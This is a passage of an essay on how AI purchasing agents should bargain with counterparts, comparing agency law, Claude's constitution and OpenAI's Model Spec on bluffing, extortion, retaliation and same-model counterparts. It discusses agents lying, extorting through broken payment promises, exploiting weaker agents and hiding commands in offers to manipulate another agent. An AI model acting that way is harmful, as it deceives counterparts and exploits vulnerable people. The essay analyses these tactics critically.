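An agent may not give away its principal's money without consent, just as an employee authorized to buy flour may not give presents to the mill. Forgiving a late payment often benefits the principal, however, because it keeps an accident from growing into a long dispute. The same leniency gains nothing against a counterpart that always defects. The agent therefore needs special permission for leniency only when it expects the principal to lose by it.

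The book trial shows how easily that permission can be missing. According to Colliander, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. A company that sold agents with the second instruction would be spending its customers' money on other people, perhaps for good reasons, and should tell its customers so.

The delegate may not cheat for the principal either. In American law, a human agent who defrauds the mill is liable even if the bakery ordered the fraud, and the bakery is usually liable too.

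### Bluffing and lying

Lawyers have had to work out which bargaining tactics count as cheating. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer acting for a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side. The commentary exempts some statements because negotiators don't take them literally, such as estimates of what something is worth and claims about what a client would accept.

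In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. This standard has no exception for bluffs about price. The table applies both standards to a purchasing agent that may pay up to $1,000.

| What the bakery's agent tells the mill | Lawyer under the Model Rules | Claude under the constitution |
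|---|---|---|
| It offers $850 and keeps quiet about its limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| It claims that it cannot go above $850 | Usually allowed | Hard to reconcile with honesty |
| It claims a rival offer of $850 that does not exist | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| It blames a bank for a payment that it held back itself | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The two standards differ only in the second row, and the bakery probably loses little there under the stricter one. The agent can still decline to reveal its limit. A bluff works only if the mill believes it, and a mill that hears the same bluff from thousands of purchasing agents will stop believing it. An agent known never to misstate its limit has an advantage when it really can't go higher, because the mill has reason to believe it when it says so. Schelling's buyer had to make a costly bet to be believed.

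The comparison with human agents fails in several ways. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the program owes no duties. A lawyer who lies can lose a licence and a broker can lose a commission, but no similar penalty deters a model. Deterrence therefore has to target the user and the developer, who may each blame the other.

A lawyer also spends hours learning what a client wants, while Anthropic's agents had only a five-minute chat. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers drew their own comparison with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass a licensing exam. They suggested that AI agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The second test seems more urgent, because a loyal agent can still serve its client badly if it misunderstands what the client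 wants.

The convention that excuses lawyers' bluffs may not carry over to AI agents either, because it depends on both sides knowing that negotiators bluff. A person buying a used car through an agent for the first time, or selling to one, may take everything the agent says literally.

### Claude's constitution on the other side of the table

Askell and colleagues divide the parties Claude deals with into principals, whose instructions it should give weight to, and non-principals. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. An AI agent negotiating for someone other than the user is a non-principal, even if it is another copy of Claude.

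Claude should treat instructions from a non-principal as information. If the mill's agent hides a command in an offer, Claude has no reason to obey it and has learned something about the mill. Claude should be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion once they are clearly adversarial or mean harm. More generally, it should apply the same values to other AI systems that it would apply to people in the same roles.

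This resembles reciprocity, but it makes courtesy and trust conditional, rather than cooperation. An agent can be polite and still pay three weeks late, so courtesy is not cooperation in the game-theoretic sense. Suspicion means checking the mill's stock figures before relying on them, which is not retaliation.

The passages attach no such condition to honesty. If the mill's agent lies about its stock, nothing in them permits Claude to answer with an inflated forecast. That rules out one of the two defections in the flour example. The other, paying late, is also doubtful if Claude has promised to pay on time. Claude can still reciprocate by ordering less, withholding its forecasts or moving the next order to another mill, and these penalties are enough for most purposes.

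Honesty also rules out most extortion in the flour trade. Against a mill that always cooperates, the χ = 3 strategy defects in 4 weeks out of 11. If each order includes a promise to pay on Friday, an agent following that strategy makes promises and plans to break some of them. It could avoid lying by announcing its policy in advance, but the mill could then refuse such an unattractive offer.

Extortion by open threat is harder to classify as allowed or forbidden. A large buyer can truthfully tell a small mill that it will lose the account unless it accepts a poor deal. The word "considerate" is a reason against making that threat, but "without representing their interests" is a reason to allow it.

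Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but they allow that rules make more sense in some conditions, such as when a lack of firm commitments would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. Repeated bargaining is a good example. If the mill knows that the bakery's agent decides each case on its merits, it has a reason to invent a good excuse every week. A fixed fee for any late delivery, known in advance, would remove that reason. Axelrod advises players to be clear for the same reason. By Anthropic's own reasoning, then, a rule may be better than case-by-case judgment for deciding when Claude retaliates or forgives.

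### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the people it affects and following relevant social and professional norms.

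Those last two affect a counterpart most. Paying on time and honouring quotes are professional norms in the flour trade, so a purchasing agent that follows them starts out cooperating. But in a trade where large customers routinely pay late, an agent that followed local practice would pay late too.

Before its revision, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) settled conflicts between instructions through a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Quoted text and tool outputs had no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gave them some. A message from the mill's agent would normally arrive in one of those forms, so the bakery's agent should treat it as evidence, not as an instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version, which lists manipulation by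 third parties as one of three sources of risk.

How far a user may change the agent's conduct depends on the kind of rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults. Context alone can change a default about tone, but only an explicit instruction can change the default of truthfulness. A user who asks for a hard negotiator therefore changes the agent's manner but not its truthfulness.

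An explicit order to lie is more difficult. OpenAI's explanation is about a user who wants the model to take a different factual stance. That user waives only the honesty the model owes them, but a bakery can't waive the honesty its agent owes the mill. If the lie would be fraud, the hard rules against breaking the law should prevent it anyway, so only lawful bluffs remain uncertain.

Some of the revisions matter for an agent that retaliates. Mowshowitz reports that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, a change he regrets. A new hard rule requires the model to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation, so an agent that locks a counterpart out of a shared server should not excuse itself by guessing that the server is a test. The model also may not get around a restriction by delegating. A purchasing agent barred from lying to the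 mill, for example, may not hire a second agent to lie for it.

The two companies differ most over the agent's own view of the common good. OpenAI wrote in March that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the world and to weigh the interests of people who are not its principals. An agent that follows their approach is more likely to refuse a lawful scheme that hurts bread buyers, such as tacit collusion between mills. An agent that follows OpenAI's is easier for its user to predict. Mowshowitz describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision widened it.

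Askell and colleagues warn that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In March, OpenAI released test scenarios that Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) as a measure of how well models follow the Spec. A principal choosing an agent should weigh tests of how it treats a defector more heavily than either document.

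### Four dispositions and two documents

The table shows what each document, on its most natural reading, implies about each of the four dispositions. Neither company uses these terms in the passages discussed here, so the entries are interpretations.

| Disposition | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocal** | Fits, if the agent retaliates by withdrawing trust or trade and never by lying | Fits, where the user wants it or the norms of the trade support it |
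| **Forgiving** | Fits, as far as it serves the user | Fits, as far as the user would want it |
| **Generous** | Fits as a way to earn more for the user, but not as a favour to the counterpart | The same |
| **Extortionate** | Conflicts with honesty if it relies on broken promises; otherwise a matter of judgment | Apparently open to a user who asks for it, short of fraud and other hard limits |

Claude's instructions about other agents and OpenAI's five values leave out most of what a game theorist would want to know. Neither document specifies how long an agent should stay suspicious, how many lapses it should overlook or how large a penalty it should impose. If the mill breaks a quote in March and behaves well afterwards, it's unclear whether the agent should still be checking the mill's figures in June. It's also unclear what the agent should do for a user who wants to extort a supplier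 within the law.

Developers have good reasons not to publish a numerical rate of forgiveness in a general document. The safe rate varies from one relationship to another, and counterparts could learn from a published rate how much they can defect without being punished. But a developer could publish a procedure without numbers. The agent would keep a record of each counterpart's conduct, give notice before it retaliates, match the penalty to the loss, and return to normal terms after a stated period of good behaviour.

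Worked examples could also fill the gap. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. An example in which a supplier fails to honor one quote and offers a plausible excuse would be more useful to a purchasing agent than one in which the supplier commits open fraud.

### The search for negotiation norms

Anthropic appears to be working on some of these questions. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's account, it wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The work covers haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and pay negotiations. Anthropic declined to comment, and the details come from unnamed people, so they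 show what the company was considering, not what it has decided.

One idea was to have the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This would deal with the consent problem. The bakery could state how much lateness its agent may overlook in a quarter, what penalty it may impose, and when it must ask for instructions. The agent could then show the mill the part about penalties and keep the bakery's top price private. The document can't settle what the agent owes the mill, because the mill hasn't signed it.

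Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check in with its principal. Frequent checks prevent expensive mistakes, but they weaken the agent's bargaining position. If the mill knows that the agent refers every refusal to the purchasing manager, it can wait for the manager to relent. Checks also delay retaliation, and the other side's software has difficulty connecting a penalty with an offence from a month earlier. An agent can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on the rule with its principal at the start and asking only about exceptions.

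The third question was how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Probability gives that word a fairly definite meaning. Suppose one customer in a hundred is a cheat who pays late a quarter of the time, while honest customers are late 1% of the time by accident. After one late payment, the chance that the customer is a cheat rises from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.25)/(0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 20%.

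An agent that treated this customer as an enemy would be wrong four times out of five. If accidents are independent, a second late payment the next week raises the chance that the customer is an enemy to 86%. But software faults tend to recur. If an honest customer who was late last week has an even chance of being late again this week, the second late payment lowers that chance to about 11%. So an agent that calculates correctly may still be paranoid because it misunderstands how accidents happen. These rates are invented, and a mill would have to estimate its own from its payment records.

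### A user who says "squeeze them"

Suppose the bakery's purchasing manager tells the agent to "squeeze" the mill. This could mean bargaining hard over price, threatening to leave, or paying late and making up excuses. Such a vague instruction is dangerous in itself, as the profit dial was in Köbis and colleagues' experiment.

Askell and colleagues tell Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to ask when they are truly ambiguous. Claude should follow an operator's instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, giving less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. An instruction to bargain hard over price easily passes this test. Claude should also be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about those that make it more restrained, so a user who asks for a gentler agent should meet less resistance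 than one who asks for a ruthless agent. The channel through which an instruction arrives also affects how Claude should treat it. In Project Deal, Anthropic put each participant's preferred style in a system prompt, where operators normally give their instructions.

Under OpenAI's approach, the agent would make sure the manager had thought about the consequences and then accept the decision. The new Spec, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The agent may point out that the mill has other customers, but it must not quietly go easy on the mill because it predicts the manager will regret the order.

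A loyal agent seldom needs to break promises to serve its principal. With an extortion factor of 2, the bakery averages 3.5 points a week and the mill 2.25. Starting from 3 points each, a price cut that moved half a point from the mill to the bakery would also give the bakery 3.5, but would leave the mill with 2.5. A mill that would accept the extortion should therefore prefer the price cut. The agent can openly ask for a lower price or longer credit and get its principal the same gain with less waste.

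Refusing to extort can still lose the bakery money if a contract fixes the price, at least until the contract is renewed, or if the mill's software can adjust its conduct but can't bargain. Late payments may also work only because the mill hasn't noticed the pattern and would object to an equivalent price cut. But then the gain depends on keeping the mill from noticing, and an honest agent can't do that by falsely promising each week to pay on time.

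### A weak agent for a vulnerable person

Suppose a widower with failing memory uses a cheap agent to renew his phone contract, and the phone company's agent runs on a far stronger model. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't notice, and this man is even less likely to notice.

The company's agent works for the company, so without the company's consent it may not give up money to even out the difference in skill. But it also can't profit from that difference by misleading the weaker agent or hiding commands in its messages, and being considerate should include stating the terms plainly. If the man's agent accepts two contracts for one phone, the company's agent should ask whether it meant to. This is also in the company's interest, because American courts can cancel a contract when one side had reason to know that the other had made a basic mistake.

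Ordinary bad bargaining is less clear. If the weak agent accepts the first offer of $60 a month when $45 was available, nobody has lied or made a mistake that a court would recognise. The law of agency and the model's published instructions both seem to let the company keep the extra $15 a month. A company that cares about such customers can cap what its agent charges anyone. A cap is more reliable than asking the agent to guess who is vulnerable, and it leaves the decision to make the concession with the company.

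Strict limits can make up for some of the skill the man's agent lacks. If the agent has no authority to pay more than $50 or sign for longer than a year, even a persuasive counterpart can't talk it into either. A relative could approve any exception. The best disposition for a weak agent is probably a simple one that it carries out reliably, because if it misreads the situation and tries to retaliate cleverly, it would hurt the person it is meant to protect.

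The company might also recognise the agent and charge accordingly. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) reports that Zach Shefska, whose firm CarEdge sells AI negotiation to car buyers, expects agents to identify themselves openly. Shefska argues that a seller may reasonably verify that an agent has its customer's authority, but shouldn't treat the customer less favourably for using one. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the distinction is useful. The man's agent can prove that it may act for him without revealing which model it runs on, and it should not disclose the model.

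### When the counterpart is the same model

If the bakery and the mill both use Claude, each copy owes its loyalty to its own user. This follows from Askell and colleagues' definition of a non-principal. Lawyers from the same firm normally can't represent opposing sides in a negotiation, partly because they share files and fees. Two copies of a model share neither unless a developer connects their memories, so the developer's main duty is to keep those memories separate.

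The copies might still share their figures to save time. The mill's agent would reveal that a pallet costs $800 to deliver, the bakery's would reveal that it is worth $1,000 to the bakery, and they would settle on $900 without haggling. The bakery would gain $100 every week. The even-handed purchasing agent in the earlier bargaining example averaged $95 because some of its negotiations failed.

That extra $5 isn't worth the risk. If the other agent is only pretending to be a copy, it can now ask for $999 and leave the bakery with almost nothing. By these figures, frankness benefits the bakery only if the other agent is more than 95% likely to be frank in return. Proof that both agents run on the same model doesn't make that likely enough, because the mill may have told its copy to take as much as it can from the bakery.

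The two principals could agree beforehand that their agents will exchange limits and split the difference, so each agent would have consent to be frank. But an honest agent can report only what its principal has told it. A purchasing manager who gives the agent a limit of $900 when the flour is worth $1,000 lowers the price to $850 without either copy telling a lie.
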